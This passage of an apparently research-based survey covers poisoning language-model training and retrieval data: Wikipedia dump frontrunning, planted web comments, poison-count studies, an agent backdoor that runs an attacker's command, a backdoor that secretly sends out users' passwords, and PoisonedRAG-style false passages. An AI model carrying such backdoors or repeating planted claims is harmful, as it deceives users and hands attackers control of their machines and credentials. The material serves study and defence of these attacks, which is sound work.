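The researchers proposed two changes to Wikipedia's dumps to counter frontrunning. The first is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period. If editors take 2.5 hours on average to find vandalism and the copying takes 24 hours, an edit made at a random time has about a 10 per cent chance (2.5/24) of being on the page when it is copied. The second is to copy the articles, wait, and then apply any corrections that trusted editors have made in the meantime. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50 to 90 per cent. Neither change stops an attacker who picks rarely visited articles or makes edits too subtle for an editor to question.

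Users of Wikipedia's data can also protect themselves by waiting. Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* describes a score, included with each edit in the company's data feed, that estimates how likely editors are to undo that edit. A customer can accept the edit immediately or wait for the next version of the page.

The reviewers who accepted the study for a security conference in 2024 objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, so it reveals no new weakness in security methods. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked this protection, and that three more had appeared without hashes since they first released their paper. Hashing was an old technique, but the study added a measurement of how rarely anyone used it and how little it would cost to exploit its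 absence.

Both attacks need a published index or a predictable dump. Hashes help only if a trustworthy original exists. Common Crawl has no trusted original and no editors who might notice a malicious change, and Carlini and colleagues left its protection to future work.

### Comments on ordinary web pages

Wikipedia provides 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, the open dataset behind the OLMo 3 language models, while Common Crawl provides 97 per cent of the documents available for it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) asked whether an outsider could get text into the Common Crawl portion. Their attacker uses a program to post comments under other people's articles, as spammers and propagandists already do. The attacker owns no websites and doesn't know which pages a crawler will visit.

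A comment can fail at several points after the attacker posts it. The program that turns a web page into plain text may drop it along with menus and other clutter, and the developer's filters may then reject the whole page. Graf and colleagues estimated the inclusion probability as a product of three terms:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered).

The first term is the probability that a page has a place for comments. The second is the probability that a comment on such a page survives conversion to plain text, and the third is the probability that the page then passes the filters.

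For the first term, the researchers searched 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl archive of late 2025 and found comments on 3.4 per cent of them. In the stored copies of those pages, they replaced the comments with their own question and answer of about 37 words, then ran the pages through the tools that produced Dolma 3. They posted nothing on real websites. The table shows what happens to 100,000 crawled pages in this process.

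| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Planted comment survives conversion to text | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Page passes simple rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% | 704 |
| Page is in English | 40.4% | 284 |
| Page passes an automatic rating of quality | 47.1% | 134 |

The last three stages together let 5.5 per cent of pages through, so the inclusion probability is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13 per cent. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. To get that many into the final dataset, an attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts (250/0.0013).

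Only about 6,500 of the 190,000 pages would have a comment section, so the attacker would give up on most pages immediately, without posting anything. But many sites ask visitors to register before commenting. In a larger sample, 23 per cent of the pages with comment systems had a form that anyone could use without an account. An attacker limited to those pages would have to try more than 800,000 pages to find enough open forms. Graf and colleagues consider up to a million pages feasible for automated software.

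By comparison, at a success rate of 6.5 per cent, it would take about 3,800 well-timed edits to get 250 poisoned articles into a Wikipedia dump, before any filtering. Those edits would all be on one site with active moderators, whereas comments could be spread over thousands of sites whose owners have no reason to share information with each other.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 per cent of Common Crawl amounts to more documents than all of Wikipedia contributes. But to reach that level, an attacker would have to comment on every page in the crawl that has a comment section.

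The estimated inclusion probability is probably higher than a real attacker would achieve. The planted texts replaced comments that had already passed any spam filters and moderators the sites used. The researchers tested posting only on their own WordPress installations, where the default settings let anonymous comments through, but live sites may be stricter. The calculation also starts from pages that Common Crawl had collected, whereas a real attack works only if the crawler returns after the comment appears. The filters came from a single open dataset, and the large AI companies may use others. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* nevertheless cites the study as evidence that planted content can enter realistic crawl pipelines.

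The wording of a comment made little difference to whether it passed the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2 per cent of the time and pages with planted ones 5.5 per cent, which Graf and colleagues did not consider a significant difference. They also had a language model rewrite the comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had survived, but survival barely improved. The filters rate whole pages, so whether a short comment gets through usually depends on the article above it.

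### Advertisements and rewritten text

Outsiders can also put text on other people's pages by paying for space through advertising networks. Graf and colleagues examined over a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages from Common Crawl. They found no text advertisements, and 93 per cent of the slots were empty. The advertisements appear only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl's crawler does not do.

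Some crawlers run the code, so the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages again in a real browser. Most advertising slots now filled, but 76 per cent of them held a separate embedded page whose content the crawler could not read as part of the text. Another 6 per cent or so contained readable text, but it consisted of Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray code, rather than anything written by an advertiser. The study excluded sponsored articles and other advertisements that a site's owner approves individually, because an attacker would struggle to place enough of them.

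Developers increasingly use a language model to rewrite crawled text in better prose before training on it. To test how this affects poison, the researchers took pages that had passed all the filters and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase them in the style of Wikipedia.

| Type of poison | What had to survive | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense output after a trigger | Trigger and nonsense | 1.2% |
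| Repetition of the user's instructions after a trigger | The repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | Trigger | 6.7% |
| Claim that one company or product is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

In the third case, the harmful answers survived 70 per cent of the time, but the backdoor cannot be activated without the trigger. Rewriting would make the comment attack far harder for some goals. If only 1.2 per cent of the nonsense poison survives, an attacker needs some 15 million attempts to place 250 documents, instead of 190,000. An ordinary opinion in fluent prose loses only about a third of its copies, because a paraphrase is meant to preserve what the text says.

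Graf and colleagues suggest other ways to block comments, whatever type of poison they contain. A developer could strip out comments when converting pages to text, or compare successive crawls and treat newly added comments with suspicion. Website owners could require an account or limit how quickly one visitor can post.

### Whether planted opinions last

The researchers also tested how this kind of poison affects models trained on it. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text from Dolma 3 mixed with short passages that favoured one name over another: Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. They then measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's choice than to the same sentence with the names swapped. An unbiased model would do so about half the time.

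When the passages made up 0.1 per cent of the training text, this rate rose by 19 to 21 percentage points at every model size. For the largest model it went from 52.5 to 71.5 per cent. At 0.001 per cent, it rose by 3 points for the smallest model and 11 for the largest. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even 0.001 per cent is 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 passages of the length used in the filtering experiment. At an inclusion probability of 0.13 per cent, an attacker would have to try nearly 8 million pages to get that many passages in. These results therefore don't show that a few hundred comments could shift the opinions of a model this size.

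The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same clean examples of conversation and safe behaviour, which removed much of the effect, and more of it in larger models. With the highest share of poison, the effect fell from 18.6 points to 7.4 in the smallest model, leaving 40 per cent, and from 19 to 2.6 in the largest, leaving 14 per cent. Those figures are for passages laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, a format that a filter could easily recognise. Passages without user and assistant labels, which look more like real comments, had almost as strong an effect before fine-tuning. Afterwards, the largest model showed no more preference for the attacker's choice than a clean model did.

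## 2023 to 2026: how much poison a language model's training data must contain

An attacker needs to know how many planted texts must reach the training set and how likely each one is to be included. Early studies of language models usually measured the poison as a share of the training data. In a web-scale dataset of a trillion tokens, even 0.1 per cent is a billion tokens. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues found that the success of the backdoors they tested depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data.

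### Poisoned instructions

Instruction tuning fine-tunes a model on many different tasks, each phrased as an instruction with sample answers. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) asked whether an attacker who contributes to a few of these tasks could also affect tasks outside the training set. They wanted the model to judge any text mentioning a chosen name as positive, whether the task was rating a product review or detecting hate speech.

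To choose the poison, they started from a simple classifier that adds up a weight for every word in a text. Let x_T be the number of times the trigger phrase occurs and s the total score of the text, with negative texts scoring below zero. Training on the text with the label "positive" then raises the trigger's weight in proportion to

x_T / (1 + e^s).

A very negative text (s = −3) that mentions the phrase once gives 0.95, and a very positive one (s = 3) gives 0.05. The best poison therefore repeats the phrase and looks negative. Wan and colleagues searched for such texts by using a language model to score how positive each one was. An attacker who can falsify labels uses very negative texts labelled as positive, while one who has to keep the labels correct uses mildly positive texts that repeat the phrase.

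The experiments used models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters, trained on ten datasets of about 500 examples each. With 100 falsely labelled examples, about 2 per cent of the data, a model with 3 billion parameters misclassified 92.8 per cent of negative texts that mentioned the trigger phrase, averaged over 13 tasks it had not trained on. When the poisoned examples were correctly labelled, the rate was 55.6 per cent with 100 examples and 77.6 per cent with 400. Accuracy on other texts did not change.

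The model took longer to learn the poisoned examples than the ordinary ones, which suggested two defences. The first was to stop training after two passes through the data instead of ten. This cut the misclassification rate to 21.4 per cent, but accuracy on clean data was 4.5 per cent lower. The second was to discard the examples that the model fitted worst. When fit was measured after two passes, discarding 6.3 per cent of the training data removed half of the poison. After six passes, the model had learned much of the poison, and removing half of it would have required discarding 53.2 per cent of the data.

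### Pretraining poison that survives alignment

Developers usually fine-tune a chatbot first on sample answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and then on pairs of answers with the better one marked (direct preference optimisation, or DPO). In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues examined whether poison from pretraining survives both steps. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned, and then fine-tuned the models on clean data. They planted four behaviours, each in separate models.

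| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish | Yes | Gibberish for up to 100% of prompts with the trigger |
| Repeat the prompt, which may contain confidential text | Yes | Above 1 billion parameters, leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Favour one product over another, or assert a false fact | No | Consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

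Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as persistent if it had any measurable effect after fine-tuning, and three of the four met that standard. The exception was the third attack, which often made the models produce incoherent text when the trigger appeared, but ordinary safety training kept them from giving harmful answers. Website owners could also use the gibberish attack to stop a RAG system from using their pages, by putting the trigger on them.

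The gibberish attack worked about as well when the researchers poisoned 0.01 per cent of the data as when they poisoned 0.1 per cent, and the effect was still clear at 0.001 per cent. But every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.001 per cent was always a million tokens. The experiment therefore could not show whether the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned data or the number of poisoned tokens.

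Zhang and colleagues considered a share of 0.1 per cent realistic because an attacker who poisoned 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia would control about 0.27 per cent of the full dataset they drew on. This is weak evidence that the attack is practical, since the 6.5 per cent estimate is based on an attacker making a timed edit to every article.

### Medical misinformation

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), by Alber and colleagues, also reports an effect from poisoning 0.001 per cent of the training data. They added false medical articles, written by a language model, to the Pile. For vaccines, 2,000 articles replaced one million of 100 billion tokens and increased harmful content in the model's output by 4.8 per cent, a result quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. The effect was small, but it required no trigger, so it could reach anyone who asked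 about the subject. It also occurred even though the Pile contains a lot of genuine medical research. Most mentions of medical concepts in the Pile come from the PubMed collections of articles and abstracts, according to the study's supplementary information.

Popular medical benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models, as NYU Langone, the medical centre that led the research, reported. A benchmark asks a fixed set of questions, which may not touch on the false claims. Alber and colleagues therefore proposed to check the model's output, using a knowledge graph, a database of established relations such as which drug treats which disease. This caught 91.9 per cent of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7 per cent. If R is the share of harmful content caught and P the share of flagged content that really is harmful,

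F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

so P was about 80 per cent, and one in five warnings was a false alarm. The method works however the false claim got into the model, but only for subjects with a reliable database to compare against.

### 250 documents at every model size

A common rule, named after the Chinchilla model, is to train a language model on about 20 tokens per parameter. Under this rule, an attacker who had to control a fixed share of the data would need over 20 times as much poison for a model with 13 billion parameters as for one with 600 million.

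Souly and colleagues tested this by pretraining 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained half of the models according to the 20-token rule and the other half, all from the two smaller sizes, on half or double the recommended amount of data. The datasets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and trained every combination three times. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens.

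They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant that the text had visibly broken down. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, which gives the share for the largest run:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens
420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 per cent.

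The models also learned the backdoor at a similar pace. Halfway through training, for instance, every model had seen half of the poisoned documents. The backdoor was about equally strong in all the models by then, even though the largest had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The threshold for this attack therefore lies between 168,000 and 420,000 poisoned tokens. Zhang and colleagues' results for gibberish fit this range quite well, since a million tokens clearly worked and 100,000 did not. The agreement may be partly luck, because their documents had a different format and their backdoor also had to survive fine-tuning.

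### Varying the mixture, the order and the stage

Souly and colleagues then changed one condition at a time, using Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed training from a published version saved halfway through and planted a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. Models learn from their data in batches, so the researchers varied how often a batch contained poison and how much it contained. Across poison shares from 0.1 to 5 per cent, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed more poisoned examples when many were packed into one batch. The researchers suspect that the model has to take a certain number of training steps on poison, and that a dense batch uses up many examples in one step.

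The count also dominated in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot, to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples required. They got a similar result with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's public service. For the switch to German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80 per cent at all three dataset sizes they tried. A formula they fitted to these runs is

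ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β),

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples costs the attacker only about five more poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas would fit the data too.

Other training choices mattered more than the amount of clean data. One was the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. At the highest rate tested, 20 poisoned examples were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German in 80 per cent of cases, while the lowest rate required 90 examples. Another was the order of the data. When Llama was trained on all the poison first and then on 100,000 clean examples, the backdoor almost disappeared, although the same amount of clean data had done little when mixed with the poison. A web attacker can't control the order, but pretraining data normally comes in random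 order, which helps the attack.

Researchers chose gibberish and a change of language because these simple behaviours can be measured before a model has learned to follow instructions. Souly and colleagues did not put the models with the gibberish backdoor through realistic post-training, but they fine-tuned the models that switched to German on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. About 100 examples reduced the attack's success rate to below 30 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 reduced it to almost zero for Pythia. This test favoured the defender, since the clean examples taught the opposite of the planted behaviour.

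### A backdoor in an agent

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues studied more harmful behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. An agent is a language model that acts by running commands or using other software. The planted behaviour was to run one fixed command that gives the attacker control of the user's computer. The attacker could add text to the pretraining data but could not change any later stage.

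The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned. They then trained each model on clean data to act as a command-line agent, using SFT, DPO and finally reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. They compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string the attacker has to place where the agent will read it, such as on a web page. The other was an ordinary type of file path already found on a particular company's computers, so users supply it themselves.

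They also compared two ways of writing the poison. Demonstrations are sample conversations in which the assistant runs the command when the trigger appears. Declarations are ordinary-looking documents, such as forum answers or change logs, that state as fact that the command belongs with the trigger. Declarations worked far better. For the largest model and the ordinary trigger, they succeeded for 92.7 per cent of prompts within 32 attempts, compared with 3.2 per cent for demonstrations. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations in post-training overwrite a learned response but do not correct a false claim the model has learned.

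The table shows the success rates of declarations after all the clean post-training, averaged over three training runs. "In 32 attempts" means the agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries at the same prompt.

| Parameters | Ordinary trigger, in 32 attempts | Ordinary trigger, per attempt | Rare trigger, in 32 attempts | Rare trigger, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
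| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues prefer the figure for 32 attempts because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. With the rare trigger, 10.5 per cent of prompts succeeded within 32 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1.8 per cent chance, about 44 per cent would have, so the successes must be concentrated on certain prompts. Chance also played a large part in training. For the middle-sized model and the ordinary trigger, the three runs ended at between 24.4 and 83.5 per cent.

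Clean models never produced the command. Poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts at unrelated command-line tasks, and they did as well as clean models on tests of ability. The two triggers are hard to compare because the rare string appeared in tasks unrelated to downloading or installing software, while the ordinary path appeared in requests to set up a system, where such a command is less out of place. Hu and colleagues describe no controls with setup requests that used other paths, so some of the 92.7 per cent may be a response to the type of request rather than the trigger.

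### Smaller amounts of poison in the agent study

Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of poison, mostly with the rare trigger and with only one training run per condition. In the largest model, the success rate in 32 attempts was 20 per cent with a poison share of 0.1 per cent, 0.8 per cent with a share of 0.01 per cent (50,000 documents), and 1.4 per cent with a share of 0.0005 per cent (2,500 documents). The last rate corresponds to 0.07 per cent per attempt. The backdoor was very unreliable at that level, but it was detectable because the command never appeared without the trigger.

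With 250 documents, the attack failed completely in all five runs, which covered all three model sizes. This does not directly contradict Souly and colleagues, whose documents were much longer. By Hu and colleagues' figures, 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, or 200 each, so their 250 documents contained about 50,000 tokens, about an eighth of what Souly and colleagues used. Neither study tested whether the number of documents or the number of tokens matters more.

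These runs are too noisy to show whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. In one run, 50,000 poisoned documents in a 40-billion-token dataset gave the middle-sized model a success rate of 20.8 per cent with the rare trigger. Roughly ten times as many in a 100-billion-token dataset had given it an average of 4 per cent.

### Count or share

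In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) separately varied the number of poisoned examples, from 25 to 3,181, and clean examples, from 795 to 3,181, across 161 fine-tuning runs. Their attacker publishes the model and controls the whole training process. The backdoor makes an agent secretly send out the user's passwords and keys once the date reaches a chosen year. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90 per cent of the time.

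No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when nearly half of the data was poisoned. Backdoors became common at about 1,000 examples. When Pallakonda and colleagues grouped the runs by the percentage of data that was poisoned, they found no steady trend. But they varied the amount of clean data only fourfold, so the evidence that adding clean data does not weaken the attack comes mainly from Souly and colleagues, who tested wider ranges.

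The share of poisoned data still affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden, because a model needs clean examples to learn when not to misbehave. Of the 36 backdoored models with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 misbehaved on no more than 2 per cent of requests without the trigger. Of the 27 with more poisoned examples than clean ones, only 7 stayed within that limit.

The number of poisoned items required varies a great deal between behaviours and training methods.

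| Study | Stage and behaviour | Too few | Smallest number reported to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Fine-tuning: positive judgements, correct labels | Under 100 | 100 (55.6% success) |
| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning: switch to German | – | 50–90 (over 80%) |
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining: gibberish | 100 | 250 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Fine-tuning: theft of credentials | Under 750 | About 1,000 |
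| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining: hidden command, after post-training | 250 | 2,500 (1.4% in 32 attempts) |

"Near-constant" therefore means that the number of poisoned documents a given attack needs stays about the same as the dataset grows, though some attacks may need more than 250.

Wan and colleagues' simple classifier shows why clean data has so little effect on a backdoor. The trigger's weight changes in proportion to x_T, the number of times the trigger occurs in a text. In a clean text x_T is zero, so the weight doesn't change, whether the dataset contains a thousand such texts or a billion. Much as in SpamBayes, where ten emails were enough to change the score of a rare word but barely moved a common one, the total amount of clean data matters little. A neural network doesn't keep a separate weight for each phrase, so clean training interferes with the backdoor to some extent,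 as the experiments on order showed.

Overall quality follows a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on randomly corrupted data, with larger poison shares than backdoor studies use. They measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ, and found that it grew approximately as a power of the poison share ε:

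Δ ≈ C·ε^a.

The simplest theory predicts a = 2. A small share of poison shifts the model's parameters by an amount proportional to ε. The loss curve is flat at the clean optimum, so a small shift raises the loss only in proportion to its square. Doubling the share would then quadruple the damage. Halder and colleagues measured exponents that were not whole numbers, and proved that no smooth theory of this kind can generally produce them.

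Their explanation is that a model learns a lot from rare, extreme examples. Limiting the influence of these examples makes a learner safer from poison but loses some of that information, and the best compromise depends on the poison share. They worked this out exactly for a form of linear regression, where a number q describes how rare the extreme examples are. The damage grows as the poison share raised to the power q/(q + 2) when the amount of data grows in step with the number of parameters, and to the power 2 − 2/q when data is plentiful. For q = 4, doubling the poison share multiplies the damage by about 1.6 in the first case and 2.8 in the second. Applying this result to real language models requires further assumptions about how they train.

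The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Perplexity on clean text averages over everything the model has learned, so every clean document counteracts the poison. A backdoor affects only inputs that contain the trigger, and clean documents rarely contain it. Poison that makes up 0.00016 per cent of the data can therefore plant a backdoor without noticeably affecting overall quality.

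False claims about vaccines or products probably fall between these cases. They have no rare trigger, and the training data also contains genuine text that contradicts them. The poison's share of the text on that subject therefore probably matters more than its share of the whole dataset.

### Do larger models retain more poison?

Researchers disagree on this, partly because they have tested different behaviours.

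| Study | Parameters | Planted behaviour | Effect on larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 0.77–11 billion | Positive judgements | Stronger |
| Wan and colleagues | 0.77–11 billion | Errors on any task | Weaker at 11 billion |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.6–7 billion | Repeating the prompt | Stronger |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.6–7 billion | The other three | No clear pattern |
| Souly and colleagues | 0.6–13 billion | Gibberish | About the same |
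| Hu and colleagues | 0.6–4 billion | Hidden command | Stronger |
| Graf and colleagues | 0.065–1.3 billion | Opinions, after fine-tuning | Weaker |

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) also found larger models more vulnerable, but only for certain planted behaviours. The usual explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, including poisoned ones. If so, they should also learn more from clean post-training, and the outcome may depend on whether that training opposes the planted behaviour.

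Several results fit this idea. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, safety training that taught models to refuse harmful requests removed a backdoor that made them comply. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for a backdoor planted during SFT. Poisoning 2 per cent of 4,500 refusal examples, or about 90, gave a success rate of over 90 per cent. In a test with less poison, clean DPO on safety data after SFT deactivated the backdoor at all three model sizes. But in Hu and colleagues' largest model, DPO on safety data barely reduced the ordinary-trigger backdoor's success rate, from 92.0 to 91.3 per cent. The safety data taught the model to refuse harmful requests, but the agent's prompts looked harmless.

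Studies differ on whether planted behavior survives later training. Graf and colleagues' largest model lost most of its planted opinions after fine-tuning on general conversation and safety examples. However, Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors survived safety training, particularly in larger models. Hubinger and colleagues had planted those backdoors by fine-tuning a finished model, which gives an attacker far more control than adding a few hundred web pages to the training data would.

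## 2023 to 2025: the first attacks on retrieval corpora

An attacker can poison a retrieval corpus by planting text that ranks high enough for the retriever to fetch it and then leads the language model to the wrong answer. The attack doesn't have to change the model's weights or survive fine-tuning. A 2023 study showed how to get a few passages fetched for thousands of questions. *PoisonedRAG*, which Zou and colleagues posted in February 2024 and published at a security conference in August 2025, showed how to control the answer as well, but only for questions the attacker picks in advance.

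### Passages that match many questions

Earlier attacks on retrievers changed a passage's rank for one question or a small group of questions. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, looked for passages that would rank high for a wide range of questions, including ones the attacker has never seen. They attacked dense retrievers, the kind that compares embeddings. The attack searches for the text a with the highest average score over n sample questions,

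(1/n) Σᵢ f_Q(Qᵢ) · f_T(a),

where f_Q encodes questions, f_T encodes passages and the dot stands for the dot product.

The dot product favours embeddings with large numbers. In the Arden Mills example, the question about the bridge had the embedding (0.8, 0.6), and the genuine passage on the bridge scored 0.96. A planted passage at (2, 2) would score 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.8. It would also outrank genuine passages for other questions whose embeddings point in roughly the same direction. But for a question about soup at (−0.6, 0.8), it would score only 0.4, below the soup recipe's 1. Zhong and colleagues therefore grouped similar sample questions into clusters and made one passage for each.

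The attack starts from a random passage in the corpus. At each of 5,000 steps, it picks a position, uses the gradient to shortlist 100 replacement tokens, and swaps in the one that raises the score most. Each finished passage is 50 tokens of near gibberish with a few relevant words. The passage for a cluster of basketball questions included the names of a well-known team and player.

Zhong and colleagues tested the attack on Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real search queries with a corpus of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. The table shows the percentage of new questions for which at least one planted passage ranked in the top 20.

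| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2 | 98.1 | 99.4 |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on web searches | 0.5 | 52.5 | 80.9 |
| ANCE | 1.0 | 14.7 | 34.3 |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0 | 10.6 | 28.3 |
| DPR, trained on NQ | 0.0 | 3.8 | 18.8 |

With 500 malicious passages, less than 0.02 per cent of the corpus, at least one ranked in the top 20 for at least 50 per cent of questions, whichever retriever was used. Contriever, which had been trained without labelled pairs of questions and passages, was by far the most vulnerable. Fifty passages made for it with NQ questions also reached the top 20 in other collections, for 94.1 per cent of questions about finance and 69.6 per cent of queries in a collection of arguments. The rates would probably be lower for the many RAG systems that fetch fewer than 20 passages.

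The attacker must have the parameters of the exact retriever in use, because passages made for one retriever almost never worked on another, even when the second was a fine-tuned version of the first. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) points out that the attack also assumes access to a complete training set of questions, which for NQ contained 132,803 questions. The attack failed completely against BM25, an older method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question.

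Simple checks could also stop these passages. GPT-2, a small language model, separated them from real Wikipedia text almost perfectly because their wording was improbable. Limiting the length of the embeddings, which removes the advantage of a passage like the one at (2, 2), cut the success rate against Contriever from 99.4 to 0.6 per cent, but it also lowered retrieval accuracy without an attack from 56.7 to 53.4 per cent. Zhong and colleagues warned that later attacks might produce fluent text.

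### Why a high rank does not control the answer

Users of an ordinary search engine read the results themselves, so an attacker can spread a message just by getting it ranked highly. Zhong and colleagues tried this by starting each passage with a conspiracy theory and optimising only the text after it. Ten such passages reached the top 20 for 59.6 per cent of questions.

In a RAG system, a language model reads the retrieved passages and writes the answer. When Zou and colleagues ran the 2023 attack against such a system, the attack's passages took 99 per cent of the places in the results but produced the attacker's chosen answer for only 1 per cent of questions, because they were gibberish and contained no claim for the model to repeat. Such passages can still do harm by crowding out useful ones. The model had instructions to say "I don't know" when the passages held no answer, so it probably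 did so often, which would make this an attack on availability.

### The objective and the two conditions in *PoisonedRAG*

The attacker in *PoisonedRAG* picks M target questions Q₁ to Q_M and a false target answer Rᵢ for each, then adds N texts per question to the corpus. If D is the clean corpus and G the set of planted texts, the attacker's problem is

maximise (1/M) Σᵢ 1[ LLM(Qᵢ; E(Qᵢ; D ∪ G)) = Rᵢ ] over the choice of G.

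E(Qᵢ; D ∪ G) is the set of k texts that the retriever fetches from the poisoned corpus, and LLM(…) is the model's answer given those texts. The bracket equals 1 if that answer is the target answer and 0 otherwise, so the whole expression is the attack success rate.

Attacks on training data had a similar structure, with the victim's training inside the attacker's optimisation. Here the inner step is a search through the corpus, which is quick to run. But the attacker can't read the corpus or query the language model, and so has no way to calculate the objective. Zou and colleagues replaced it with two conditions for each planted text:

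- The retrieval condition: the text is among the k that the retriever fetches for the target question.
- The generation condition: a language model gives the target answer when it reads this text alone.

PoisonedRAG calls both its retrieval condition and its generation condition necessary. A text that the retriever never fetches can't affect the answer. The generation condition, that a text must persuade the model on its own, is closer to a rule of thumb, since several texts might persuade the model together when none would alone. It is meant to select texts that are likely to work whatever else the retriever fetches.

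### Two parts for two conditions

The conditions can conflict. The text most similar to a question is the question itself, but it contains no answer. A convincing false passage, on the other hand, may be worded too differently from the question to rank high. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text P from two parts,

P = S ⊕ I,

where ⊕ means joining them end to end. I is a false passage that meets the generation condition, and S is there to raise the rank.

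The attacker has a language model write I, a passage of about 30 words that supports the target answer. The attacker then gives a model the passage and the question, and checks whether it returns the target answer. If it doesn't, the attacker asks for a new version, up to 50 times. With GPT-4 as the writer, the NQ passages needed an average of 1.62 queries each. The model used for the check serves as a surrogate, as in earlier poisoning attacks, because the attacker never sees the victim's model.

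In the black-box version, where the attacker knows nothing about the retriever, S is a copy of the target question. In the Arden Mills example with k = 2, the two genuine passages scored 0.96 and 0.80. A false passage about the bridge that scored 0.75 would not reach the model, but it would rank first if adding the question raised its score to 0.97.

In the white-box version, the attacker has the retriever's parameters and can calculate a better S:

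S = the S′ that maximises Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(S′ ⊕ I)).

The search starts with the question and swaps tokens using the same gradient method as Zhong and colleagues. It takes about 26 seconds per text and turns the question into a jumble of words, but the false passage stays readable.

### Results

Zou and colleagues randomly chose 100 factual questions from each of three datasets, in batches of ten, and used GPT-4 to generate a wrong answer to each. In the main experiments, they planted five texts per question. The Contriever retriever selected five texts for each question (k = 5), which were then given to PaLM 2, a Google language model.

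| Dataset | Clean texts in the corpus | Correct answers without attack | Black-box success | White-box success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% | 94% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% | 90% |

On Natural Questions (NQ), the black-box attack succeeded 88 to 97 per cent of the time across eight language models. Knowing the retriever hardly helped the attacker. The white-box attack used that knowledge to swap tokens in its texts, which were usually retrieved slightly more often, but the swaps may have blurred their meaning. The black-box attack used a plain copy of the question instead, which may help the model connect the false passage with what the user asked.

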